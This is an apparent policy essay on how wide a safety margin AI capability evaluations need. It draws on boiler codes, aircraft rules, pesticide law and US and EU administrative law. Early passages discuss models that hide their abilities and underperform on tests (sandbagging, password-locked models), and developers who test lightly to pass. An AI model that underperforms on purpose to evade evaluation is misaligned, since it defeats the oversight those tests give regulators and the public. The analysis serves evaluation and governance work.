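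That confusion matters less for a capability threshold. If fine-tuning raises a score from 30 to 62, the model is over a red line of 60 whether it was hiding the ability or needed more training. Worst-case testing can therefore work even when testers cannot explain why a score rose.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Their tests also had clear correct answers, and training on different tasks did not restore performance. The experiments therefore support fine-tuning as a standard part of testing, but do not show that it restores full performance.

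### When no margin is wide enough

A margin works only if the developer can put some limit on the gap between the score and the true capability. Suppose a model could reach 70 but imitates a weaker one and scores 10. It would pass with a 20-point margin, and even with a 45-point one. Greenblatt and colleagues compare hidden abilities with how Volkswagen concealed its cars' high emissions. A slightly stricter emissions limit would not have solved that problem, because the test results did not reflect what the cars emitted on the road.

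The same problem arises when a developer calculates a margin from a distribution of gains. Suppose a model, whatever its score, has a 2% chance of having enough hidden ability to put it over the red line. Then no margin can reduce the chance of a miss below 2%, and a developer aiming for 1% would have to reject every model. If fine-tuning exposed the ability in nine out of ten such cases, the chance of missing it would fall to 0.2%, and an ordinary margin could cover the other sources of error.

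Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning stops working for abilities beyond those of humans, because nobody can supply the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues got weak results from poor examples, which supports this concern. Reinforcement learning may still help where testers can check an answer automatically, as with a software exploit, but it is harder to use for a biological plan that nobody can safely test.

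### Two developers with the same model

A fixed margin also gives developers a reason to test badly. Suppose two developers have identical harmless models that could never score above 50. One uses basic prompts and gets a score of 30. The other adds tools, fine-tunes the model and gets 46. With a cut-off of 40, only the developer that tested more thoroughly faces extra duties.

Developers would be tempted to report low scores under either approach. But a developer that skipped fine-tuning would break a worst-case testing rule, whereas under a fixed margin it could comply fully and benefit from its weak test.

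A possible remedy is a sliding margin, which narrows as the developer shows that it has tested harder. The European code's "similarly safe or safer" route already ties its margin to uncertainty. In the table, the sliding margin is 26 points after light testing and 8 after worst-case testing. The second pair of developers has a dangerous model that could reach 64.

| Model | Testing | Score | Fixed margin of 20 | Sliding margin |
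|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, could reach 50 | Light | 30 | Passes at 50 | Passes at 56 |
| Harmless, could reach 50 | Worst-case | 46 | Fails at 66 | Passes at 54 |
| Dangerous, could reach 64 | Light | 30 | Passes at 50 | Passes at 56 |
| Dangerous, could reach 64 | Worst-case | 58 | Fails at 78 | Fails at 66 |

Under the sliding margin, both developers of the harmless model pass, because testing harder raised the score by 16 points but narrowed the margin by 18. If the margin had narrowed by only 10 points, the careful developer would have failed again.

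Testing harder should usually benefit the developer if the margin reflects what the tests still miss. In the worked example with a 26.5-point margin, the typical missed gain was 13.9 points. If better testing halves both that gain and the uncertainty about it, the score rises by about 7 points on average, while the margin falls to about 14.1. The developer ends up 5.5 points better off because it needs a smaller allowance for uncertainty.

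This remedy is weak in the case of the dangerous model, because a developer that suspects its model has an unusually large hidden gain is better off testing lightly, accepting the 26-point margin and passing. It could also run the harder test in private and report only the easier one. A sliding margin therefore needs a minimum standard of testing for models near the red line and a duty to report every relevant score.

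It also needs a sound measure of effort. Spending is a poor measure because extra computation may not improve results. OpenAI found that having gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores. Better evidence would be that further work no longer raises the score, or that an independent team cannot beat it. A developer could also hide an ability in a model and measure how much of it the testers recover, though recovering a planted ability would justify only part of the reduction.

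A sliding margin has an advantage for small developers. Fine-tuning a model to be dangerous requires expertise, money and secure storage for the result. A start-up whose model scores 10 could accept the wide margin and avoid that work, while a company whose model scores 45 would have good reason to do it.

### What worst-case testing leaves uncovered

Worst-case testing replaces most of the allowance for techniques adversaries already have, but it cannot include techniques nobody has invented yet. The dangerous model in the table scored 58 after the hardest available test, so it would have passed under a rule with no margin. A scaffold built next year might add the missing 6 points.

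How much margin to keep for later enhancements depends on whether the developer can test the model again. If these enhancements triple effective compute each year, as Anthropic estimates, and each doubling adds 6 points, they would add about 5 points in six months. A 5-point margin may be enough for a hosted model that the developer retests on schedule and can withdraw, though the developer would need to allow separately for its own updates. An open-weight model stays in circulation, and two years of the same progress would add about 19 points, nearly as much as the original 20-point margin.

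That estimate may be too high for an open-weight model, since a worst-case test may already include some of the gains, and newer open-weight models may overtake the old one within two years. But the second reason concerns marginal risk, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could still take open-weight models past the High or Critical threshold.

Sampling error also remains, and neither rule helps if the test measures the wrong skill.

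For a model near the red line, worst-case testing is the better rule, with a margin added for sampling error and techniques developed later. A fixed margin alone is easier to defend when a model scores far below the line and its developer has no reason to suspect that it is much more capable than tests have shown.

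## What engineering codes teach about fixed safety factors

Engineers had to choose between wider margins and better testing long before AI developers did. A steel tank must hold its working pressure even if the steel is slightly weak, a weld is poor or the owner runs it too hard. To allow for such problems, engineers divide the material's strength by a design factor, also called a safety factor, to get the highest stress they permit.

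### A worked example for a steel tank

A thin-walled cylinder bursts at a pressure of roughly

*P* = *S* × *t* / *r*,

where *S* is the tensile strength of the steel (the stress at which it breaks), *t* is the thickness of the wall and *r* is the radius. Suppose the steel breaks at 420 megapascals, the wall is 10 millimetres thick and the radius is 700 millimetres. The tank would burst at 6 megapascals, or 60 bar, about 60 times atmospheric pressure. With a design factor of 4, its highest permitted pressure is 15 bar.

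Steel also yields, or stretches permanently, before it breaks. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) explains that the main American code generally also limits stress to two-thirds of the yield strength. If this steel yields at 230 megapascals, this second rule limits the pressure to 21.9 bar. The designer must use the lower of the two limits, which here is still 15 bar.

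Steam-engine makers once chose their own safety factors. According to Farm Collector, a magazine about old machinery, these varied by year, manufacturer and model, and caused confusion and arguments.

### How the factor fell from 5 to 3.5

There were often no consistent rules for early boilers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes the 1865 boiler explosion on the steamship Sultana, which killed more than 1,500 people on the Mississippi. ASME appointed a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code and first published it in 1914. The table applies ASME's later design factors for ordinary pressure vessels to the example tank.

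| Period | Design factor | Permitted pressure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | 12 bar | Early practice |
| During the war | 4 | 15 bar | To save steel |
| Late 1940s | 5 | 12 bar | Return to the pre-war rule |
| From about 1950 | 4 | 15 bar | Probably the good record of wartime vessels |
| From 1999 | 3.5 | 17.1 bar | Better steel, welding and inspection |

The evidence for the 1940s is thin, because it comes mainly from an engineers' online forum. In the thread *1949 Code Allowables*, the user jharris3 reports that the code allowed a stress of 13,750 pounds per square inch for one steel in 1943 and 1952, but only 11,000 in 1949. These figures are consistent with a safety factor of 4 in 1943 and 1952 and 5 in 1949, since 13,750 × 4 and 11,000 × 5 both give a strength of 55,000. Another user, MIMFFS, in *1946 ASME Sect 8*, dates the wartime change to 1944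 and the permanent one to 1951. The 1943 figure suggests that the wartime change came earlier, so the order of the changes is more reliable than the exact years.

The first reduction was therefore an emergency measure, and engineers had not shown beforehand that a factor of 4 was safe enough. Someone replying in the first thread plausibly guesses that the committee later kept 4 because few wartime vessels had caused trouble.

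The second reduction is much better documented. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) reviewed burst tests, failure data, toughness, manufacturing methods and foreign codes. ASME first allowed a factor of 3.5 through two code cases, which are rulings that supplement the code, and then added it to the code on July 1, 1999. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes the decision to half a century of progress in steelmaking, fracture research, welding and inspection. ASME left the limit on yield strength unchanged.

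### Lower factors for better analysis

ASME also allows lower safety factors when designers analyse a vessel more closely. Its ordinary rules, Division 1, set wall thickness by formula and do not require detailed stress analysis. In 1968 it published alternative rules, Division 2, for designers who calculate stresses in detail. ASME (1969) explained that detailed analysis could replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, notes that computer methods for such analysis became useful only in the early 1960s.

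Division 2 has used a factor of 3, and its current rules also allow 2.4 for a class of vessels that require a qualified engineer to certify the design specification. With a factor of 3, the example tank could run at 20 bar. A factor of 2.4 would by itself allow 25 bar, but the yield limit would cap the pressure at 21.9 bar.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Design Notes* report that ASME's rules used a safety factor of 3 for nuclear parts and 5 for heating boilers, even though a nuclear failure would be far worse. The nuclear factor was lower because nuclear parts had to go through much more testing, inspection and analysis. A sliding margin for AI follows the same logic, although an inspector can check a weld more easily than a regulator can check how well a developer elicited a model's abilities.

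Even with good analysis, the design factor only approximates how far a vessel is from bursting. Lower and colleagues explain that the factor of 2.4 also has to cover uncertainty about materials, loads, welding, shape and the design method. The code has no rule for calculating when a particular vessel will burst. Researchers at the University of Kansas burst several test vessels in the 1970s, and calculations for those designs gave margins of about 2.8 to 3.2, close to the nominal 3. AI developers have no comparable check on their margins.

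Engineers also set separate margins for some dangers. The foreword to ASME's 1943 code refers to a "margin for deterioration in service", and designers today often add wall thickness for corrosion. For metal fatigue, caused by repeated loading, Division 2 applies a factor of 20 to the number of cycles and a factor of 2 to the stress. At very high numbers of cycles, the factor on cycles makes little difference, so the factor on stress determines the margin. An AI rule could similarly state a margin in both test points and effective compute and apply the stricter one, because a point represents more computation on some parts of a test than on others.

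### Numbers in European law, with a way around them

The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive (*Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) puts stress limits directly into law. For many ordinary steels, the limit is two-thirds of the yield strength or five-twelfths of the tensile strength (a design factor of 2.4), whichever is lower.

The directive then reduces the limit for welded joints that receive less testing. It multiplies the permitted stress by 1 if tests show no significant defects in the whole series of joints, by 0.85 if inspectors test joints at random, and by 0.7 if inspectors only examine the joints by eye. The example tank could run at 21.9, 18.6 or 15.3 bar. The manufacturer can choose whether to pay for more testing, but cannot use the higher pressure without it.

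These limits apply "as a general rule". A manufacturer that does not follow them must show that its design achieves "an equivalent overall level of safety". CABF (2025), a forum of the bodies that assess such equipment, also treats the limits as binding unless the manufacturer has shown this. Britain carried the stress limits into its own regulations, in *Schedule 2 Essential Safety Requirements*.

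The European Union's *Directive 2014/29/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers simpler pressure vessels, requires walls at least 2 millimetres thick for steel and 3 millimetres for aluminium, even if a calculation would allow thinner ones.

The European AI code requires an "appropriate" margin and lets the developer choose the number. A rule modelled on the Pressure Equipment Directive could instead set a default of, say, 26 points and accept 10 from a developer that proved its model was equally safe. The developer would then have to justify the smaller margin, rather than the regulator having to show that it was too small. Equal safety would be difficult to prove. Two tank designs can undergo the same pressure test, but AI developers would first have to agree on how to estimate the chance of missing a dangerous model.

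### How a private code becomes law

ASME is a private organisation, and volunteer experts write its code. The code becomes binding when a government adopts it, and ASME says 49 of the 50 US states and all Canadian provinces have done so. Inspectors from outside the manufacturer, such as insurance company employees, then help enforce it.

Governments usually adopt a particular edition of a code. US Coast Guard rules, for example, incorporate the 2019 edition of Division 1 (eCFR). States can update their rules by adopting a newer edition, as the Wisconsin Legislature's records describe. Adopting a specific edition lets a legislature use detailed technical rules without writing them, and stops a private committee from changing the law on its own. But the law can fall behind the code. Federal pipeline rules still relied on older editions when Lower and colleagues compared the 2007 and 2021 versions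 for the US Department of Transportation.

When a code lowers its safety factor, regulators must also decide whether the new factor applies to equipment already in use. When ASME lowered its factor from 4 to 3.5, Indiana officials expected owners to use the change to justify running old vessels at higher pressures or with worn walls. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* records that in 2007 the board unanimously reaffirmed its refusal to allow this. Old vessels still lacked the better steel and welds of newer ones. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to apply a narrower margin to an old model until its developer retested it with the better methods that justified the change.

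### Why aircraft can use 1.5

Aircraft designers cannot use a safety factor of 4, because the extra metal would make an aircraft too heavy. For large aircraft, the US regulation 14 CFR 25.303 generally requires a factor of 1.5 on the limit load, the highest load expected in service. If a wing has a limit load of 100 tonnes, it must withstand 150 tonnes for at least three seconds without failing. Another rule, 14 CFR 25.625, requires a further factor of 1.15 for fittings, the parts that join the structure together, if the manufacturer hasn't proved their strength in suitable tests. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 1.73.

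Aircraft can use a safety factor as low as 1.5 because manufacturers test structures heavily, airlines inspect them, and investigators study failures. In 2006, an Airbus A380 wing broke in a ground test at about 1.45 times the limit load, slightly below the requirement, and Airbus strengthened it. An AI developer that wants a narrow margin because false alarms are expensive would need comparably strong evidence from testing.

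Better knowledge does not always lead to a lower safety factor. The factor for aircraft has remained at 1.5 since the 1930s, although materials and analysis have improved greatly.

### Separate factors for buildings

A single factor treats every source of uncertainty alike. Older American rules for steel buildings limited the stress in a simple tension member, such as a hanging rod, to 60% of its yield strength, equivalent to a factor of about 1.67. But engineers can predict the weight of a floor much more accurately than the weight of the people and furniture on it. Load and resistance factor design, which the American Institute of Steel Construction introduced in 1986, separates the two. For the hanging rod, a common version is

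0.9*R* ≥ 1.2*D* + 1.6*L*,

where *R* is the rod's calculated strength, *D* is the permanent load and *L* is the load from people and furniture. The 0.9 allows for a rod that is weaker than calculated. Suppose two rods each carry 150 kilonewtons. The first carries 120 of permanent load and 30 of variable load, while the second carries 30 and 120. The old rule requires a strength of 250 kilonewtons for both, but the new one requires 213 for the first and 253 for the second.

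Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues (1980) explained how they chose the load factors in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. They estimated how reliable existing designs were, then chose the factors together to give new designs a similar and more consistent reliability. For ordinary permanent and variable loads, their target was a reliability index of about 3. Assuming a bell curve, that means a failure probability of about 1 in 740 over a building's life. Real buildings collapse much less often, so the figure is mainly useful for comparing designs.

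An AI margin could use separate factors too. Suppose a rule multiplies the typical missed gain by 1.9 and the progress expected before the next test by 1.2, and subtracts both from the red line. The first factor roughly reproduces the earlier 26.5-point margin, and the second is invented for illustration. With a red line of 60, a typical missed gain of 13.9 points and 12 points of expected progress, the highest passing score is about 19. Testing every month rather than every six months would raise that score to 31, and halving the missed gain instead would raise it to 32. A developer can therefore see how much each improvement would raise the passing score. The regulator would still need enough data to choose the factors, whereas building engineers had decades of measurements.

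### What a probability leaves out

A probability of failure covers only the errors included in the calculation. In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that engineers need both approaches. They describe five problems that safety factors guard against: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, a mistaken theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often measure the first two and give them probabilities, but the other three are much harder to quantify.

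All five have counterparts in AI. Attackers may try harder than expected, or a test score may be low by chance. Developers can estimate both, at least roughly. But the test may measure the wrong skill, a new kind of tool may appear, or a tester may make a mistake, as when Anthropic left basic prompting techniques out of some of its early tests. A calculation that allows only for past elicitation gains and sampling error would miss these last three.

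Doorn and Hansson still consider probabilities useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. Nobody can show that a design factor is large enough for an unknown danger, and the factor helps only against dangers that extra strength can prevent. In ASME's 1969 explanation, protection against brittle fracture, in which metal suddenly cracks, comes from the choice of material instead of the stress calculation. Similarly, a wider margin can absorb a 6-point gain from an unexpected tool, but it cannot protect against a model that hides most of its ability.

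A rule could combine the approaches by adding a separate allowance to the calculated margin. If the calculation gives 26.5 points, a regulator might add 5 for problems nobody has measured. Keeping the two amounts separate would matter later, because better data on elicitation would justify reducing the calculated margin but not necessarily the allowance.

### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between boilers and AI models is the scale of measurement, so nobody can apply the boiler code's factor of 4 to a test score. Pressure has a true zero, and doubling it doubles the stress in the boiler wall, so a factor of 4 means the same at 10 bar and at 100. A model that scores 30 on a test isn't half as dangerous as one that scores 60. Effective compute does allow ratios, which is why Anthropic and Google could state sixfold buffers, but neither could show how a sixfold difference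 in compute related to danger.

Materials are also more predictable than AI models. Steel of a given grade has a specified minimum strength, and next year's batch will behave much like this year's. But a new model may gain far more from a larger token budget than its predecessor did. AI does have the advantage that every copy of a model has the same weights, while every tank has slightly different welds, but this also means that one testing error affects every copy.

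AI models are also harder to test than pressure vessels. Manufacturers can burst a sample tank to learn its actual strength. The Pressure Equipment Directive also sets the pressure for water tests of vessels at no less than 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure, or more if a second formula gives a higher figure. The closest equivalent for a model is worst-case elicitation, but testers cannot tell whether they have reached the model's maximum capability.

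Engineers can also limit the load. A relief valve opens if the pressure rises too far, and the directive allows brief surges of no more than 10% above the maximum allowable pressure. A company that hosts its model can similarly restrict how people use it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. And unlike steam, attackers deliberately search for weaknesses that the testers missed.

Boilers failed often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. Nobody should wait for AI catastrophes to provide the same kind of data, but repeated tests of released models could supply some of it.

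These differences are good reasons not to expect the precision of a modern building code, but weaker reasons to have no number at all. ASME's factor of 5 gave manufacturers and inspectors a common rule decades before engineers could analyse stresses in detail. But early boiler engineers had a physical scale and a record of explosions, so a first AI margin would be more of a guess than theirs was.

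It is therefore important to plan for revising the margin. ASME took nearly 50 years to lower its safety factor from 4 to 3.5, while developers may need to update their estimates of missed capability with each new model. Revisions should also be able to raise the margin, as when the boiler factor returned to 5 after the war.

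## Deciding who fixes the size of the margin

A standards body could set the margin for AI, as ASME did for boilers, and governments could then make it binding. Alternatively, a legislature could write the margin into a statute, a regulator could set it by rule, or each developer could choose and justify its own, as the European code allows today.

The main argument for putting a number in statute is that developers otherwise loosen their own margins, and the main argument against is that any number would soon be out of date. US law has precedents for both approaches. A 1996 pesticide law contains a number, while the Clean Air Act requires a margin without giving one.

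### The case for a statutory number

A wide margin burdens the developer with delayed releases and extra safeguards, while most of the harm from a narrow one would fall on other people. A developer that sets its own margin can also change the rule just as one of its models approaches the threshold.

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and two of the revisions came shortly before a release they affected. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 later that month. On May 26, 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it judged to be below that threshold, though with less confidence than for earlier models.

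Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights. It said the 2026 revision matched the threat more closely, but didn't say in its summary of the change whether the threshold became harder to reach. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. The timing therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic loosened its rules to suit a model. But as with Google's reset of its CBRN alert, outsiders can't easily tell a justified correction from a convenient one when the same company writes the rule, tests the model and judges the result.

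Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic now says it cannot commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, because if it paused while others continued, the developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace". Margins create the same problem. If scores rise by 2 points a month, a company with a 26-point margin reaches its cut-off eight months before an equally advanced rival with a 10-point margin.

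A number in statute would deal with both problems. No company could change it in the month of a release, every competitor would face the same one, and a court could easily see that a score of 45 is above a limit of 40.

The think tank CFG and the AI developer Anthropic both accept that developers should not be the final judges. CFG makes this point about open-weight releases. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate. It suggests that, until that happens, standards bodies or auditors could review those arguments under voluntary schemes. Anthropic wants outsiders to judge each case and does not propose a fixed margin.

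### The case against

The clearest argument against fixing the margin in law also comes from Anthropic. When it dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, it warned that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

In the worked example, the margin should rise from 26.5 points to 32.5 if new tools doubled the typical missed gain, and fall to 20.5 if better testing halved it. A statute that still required 26.5 points would be too lax in the first case and too strict in the second. On a harder test, 26.5 points would also represent a different amount of capability.

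In July 2025, less than a year after the EU's AI Act came into force, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties for models with systemic risk. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

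An outdated computing threshold mostly errs on the side of caution by catching too many models, which is a nuisance for developers. But an outdated margin could err in either direction, and could easily be too narrow for newer models because they gain more from large token budgets.

This is a strong argument against a number that only a legislature can change, but it doesn't support leaving the choice to developers, because a regulator can revise a number too. The pesticide law, for example, sets a default and lets a regulator depart from it.

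### The tenfold margin for children

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much pesticide may remain on food. It has traditionally started with a dose that causes no observed harm in animal studies and divided it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If animals show no harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 1 milligram per kilogram a day.

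The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added another factor of 10 for infants and children, which lowers the limit in the example to 0.1 milligrams. The extra factor accounts for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. EPA may use a different factor only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children.

EPA has usually departed from the tenfold factor. In *EPA Children's Health*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined decisions on 412 pesticides from 1996 to 2012. EPA used a lower factor for 308 of them, or 75%, and a higher one for about 3%. In March 2000, after its first 105 decisions, EPA had applied a factor of 10 or more in only a quarter of them. It had found no extra factor necessary in 56, according to GAO's *Children and Pesticides*.

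Later reviews found similar or lower rates, though they counted different things. Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont examined over 700 decisions from 2006 to 2024 and found the tenfold factor in only 15%, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*. Naidenko's *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (2020), written for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, reviewed 59 risk assessments. EPA had applied an extra factor of any size in only 12% of the long-term dietary assessments, excluding those for organophosphates, a family of insecticides that affect the nerves.

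These figures alone don't show that EPA misused its power. Congress made the factor depend partly on missing data, so EPA should lower it when manufacturers fill the gaps. For pyrethroids, a common group of insecticides, EPA first reduced the factor from 10 to 3, then removed it after what EPA's *Newly Available Data to be Incorporated into Pyrethroid Proposed Interim Decisions* (2019) describes as a thorough review of recent data. An AI developer that earned a narrower margin through worst-case testing would be using the exception in the same way.

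Other departures are harder to defend. In 1998, EPA scientists recommended a tenfold factor for the fungicide tebuconazole. In 2008, the agency adopted a factor of 3 instead, based on an analysis that Naidenko reports it had not published. EPA's children's health office took no part in any of the 412 decisions GAO examined. The office learned from outsiders in 2011 that the agency was considering removing the factor for some uses of the insecticide chlorpyrifos.

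Chlorpyrifos also shows how politics can affect a default even when the number in the statute stays at 10. EPA proposed the full tenfold factor for organophosphates in 2015, then reversed that decision for chlorpyrifos in 2017, after a change of administration. A court later gave the agency 60 days to show that the permitted residue levels were safe or revoke them, as Schade describes. After another court ruled against the resulting ban, farmers could again use chlorpyrifos on eleven food crops, according to Chervenak (2025), in *Incorrect & Pernicious*.

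### What the courts required

Courts have mostly accepted EPA's technical judgement but insisted that it explain its departures. The Ninth Circuit's *Northwest Coalition v. EPA* (2008) concerned seven pesticides. EPA had reduced the factor to 3 for four of them and applied no extra factor to the other three.

The environmental groups that sued argued that EPA could not rely on computer models of pesticides in drinking water, because only measurements were reliable data. The court disagreed, noting that nobody can sample the whole country's water supply. It also allowed EPA to go ahead without waiting for studies the agency had requested on effects on the developing nervous system.

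But the judges sent three of the decisions back because EPA had not explained its choice of numbers. The agency had pointed to studies showing no special sensitivity in young animals, but it had not shown why those results justified a factor of 3 instead of, say, 5 or 8. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that the groups had never raised that objection with EPA and that the agency had followed well-established scientific principles.

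In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), the Second Circuit reached a similar result for the insecticide dichlorvos. EPA had relied on a study in which six people were paid to swallow the chemical daily for three weeks, and had not explained why it used less than the tenfold factor. The court set aside that part of EPA's decision. A year later, EPA again chose a factor of 3, with a longer explanation. GAO quotes EPA's admission that it had used "a form of short-hand that hid rather than elucidated its reasoning".

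A legal default therefore gave the public a right to an explanation, though not necessarily a wider margin. Few people used that right. By 2013, EPA had counted five legal challenges to more than ten thousand decisions. The cases were also slow. EPA set limits for the seven pesticides in 2001 and 2002, and the court ruled in 2008. An AI company could release and retire several models in that time.

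### A margin without a number

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", but it lets EPA choose the numbers. EPA tightened its ozone standard in 1997, 2008 and 2015 under that same wording.

Industry groups challenged the 1997 standards for ozone and fine particles. A federal appeals court held that EPA's reading of the Act gave the agency so much freedom that it amounted to lawmaking power, which the Constitution reserves for Congress. The Supreme Court rejected that view in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001).

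Congress may delegate a decision if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Casebriefs' *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc* explains that the Court read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor more lenient than necessary, and found this well within the limits on delegation. Congress could therefore probably tell a regulator to set an adequate AI margin without specifying the number, as long as it made clear what the margin should protect.

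The Supreme Court also held that the "modest words" of the Act did not let EPA consider the cost of meeting the standards. If Congress required an "adequate margin of safety" for AI without mentioning costs, a court might likewise stop the regulator from considering the benefits lost when a harmless model crosses the line.

The expected-cost rule would then no longer work. If a false alarm costs nothing, the rule allows no chance of a miss, so no model could pass. The regulator would have to decide on safety grounds alone how much risk was acceptable.

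Excluding costs prevents companies from using their expenses to argue for a weaker standard. In Zicklin School of Business' *What A Zicklin Prof's Research Taught Us* (2026), Watnick objects to a White House commission's hint that food production costs should affect pesticide limits, noting that the 1996 law does not allow this for most pesticides. For AI, however, over-inclusion can deprive researchers and defenders of useful models, which is a good case for counting that loss. Congress should state explicitly whether costs count.

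### Delegated numbers after Loper Bright

Under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Congress can still delegate the choice of a number. Goodson (2025) distinguishes ambiguous wording from wording that openly gives an agency discretion, which courts must still respect. The Cato Institute quotes the Court's examples, which include laws that let an agency regulate within limits such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) adds that Chevron never governed standards that Congress had expressly told an agency to set.

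An agency's control over the size of the margin would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the AI law. If the law required developers to keep "a reasonable margin" but gave no agency the power to define one, a court could reject an agency's announcement that this meant 26 points and substitute its own reading. If the law instead required the agency to set the margin by rule, the court would ask whether the agency had stayed within its powers and explained its choice.

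Watnick and Beaumont argue that courts may no longer defer to EPA when it lowers the children's factor. That is plausible for questions about what the statute means, such as whether a computer model can count as "reliable data", but less likely for technical judgements, such as whether a particular study supports a factor of 3. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) notes that courts still give weight to an agency's factual findings and policy choices when the record supports them.

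Early evidence suggests that delegated powers can survive *Loper Bright*. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Second Circuit Upholds FCC Forfeiture* (2025) reports that the court upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million after finding that Congress had given the FCC some discretion. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* found that *Loper Bright* had not yet substantially unsettled health regulation. These examples offer only general reassurance because neither involved a safety margin.

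### How the EU can change its numbers

The AI Act took more than three years to pass, but it provides a quicker way to revise some of its figures. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, which amends specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

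The Commission has the power to revise the threshold, but it may not use it. The code's chairs urged it to update the threshold and suggested that it explore thresholds based on capability. Article 51 covers only the criteria for deciding which models have systemic risk. It does not let the Commission put a number on the safety margin, because the margin requirement is in the code, not in the Act.

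The simplest way to add a number would be to revise the code. Its chairs recommended reviewing it every two years, starting in mid-2027, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to publish guidance as technology changed, which could include a suggested margin. A number in the code would bind only its signatories, although the Commission could use it as a benchmark for other companies.

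A harmonised standard could also contain a margin. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Commission made its first request for standards under the AI Act in 2023. That request concerned high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models, and the standards bodies missed its original deadline of April 2025. The delay suggests that the process may be too slow for a margin that may need revising every year. According to the code, companies may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

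### Comparing the four choices

| Who chooses | Expertise | Speed of revision | Predictability | Resistance to pressure | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Limited | Usually years | High | Strong once the law has passed | To voters |
| Regulator | Good if it can hire specialists | Months to years | Fairly high | Depends on its independence | To courts and the legislature |
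| Standards body | High, but often drawn from industry | Often years | High | Weak if developers dominate | Indirect, through governments that adopt the standard |
| Developer | Highest for its own model | Days or weeks | Low for outsiders | Weak | Limited, unless a regulator can reject its choice |

Writing a margin into law protects it from political pressure only after the bill passes. California legislators removed the margin from SB 1047 about four months after the bill was introduced, and opponents would have found a numerical margin even easier to attack.

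Regulators have less inside knowledge than developers, but governments can narrow the gap by hiring experts. The code's chairs praised the UK's AI Security Institute for using higher pay and faster hiring to recruit leading specialists. They recommended expanding the European AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and creating a team to follow developments at the frontier, since nobody in the office had that job. A regulator without such staff would probably have to accept whatever margin developers proposed.

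A standards body is better suited to defining the test than to deciding how much risk the public should accept. Its experts can agree on token budgets, tools and scoring, which would make margins comparable between companies. But many of the people who understand frontier testing work for the companies that would have to keep the margin, and a technical committee has no special authority to decide whether the public should tolerate a 10% or a 1% chance of missing a dangerous model.

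Developers should still supply much of the evidence, because they know their models best and can test them first. But they are the worst placed of the four to make the final choice, because they gain the most from a narrow margin.

### A default with evidence-based departures

In the most promising arrangement, a legislature sets the acceptable chance of a miss, a regulator turns it into a default margin for each test, and a developer can ask for a smaller margin if it has the evidence. If better testing cut the margin needed for a 10% limit from 26.5 points to about 14, the regulator could lower the default without a new vote in the legislature.

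This differs from the pesticide law, in which Congress fixed the factor itself. A fixed factor suits chemical doses but not test scores, which have no true zero. A probability would stay valid when the test changed, but it is harder to check, because the margin for a 1% chance of a miss can nearly double depending on the curve assumed for missed gains. The regulator would therefore have to publish its assumptions as well as its number. Otherwise, it could weaken the rule by choosing a curve that gives a smaller margin.

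The pesticide record suggests that a developer departing from the default margin should have to show why its evidence supports the particular margin it wants, which is the explanation the Ninth Circuit found missing. For example, a developer that asks for 14 points should have measurements that rule out 20. The regulator should also be able to require more than the default, as EPA did for about 3% of pesticides.

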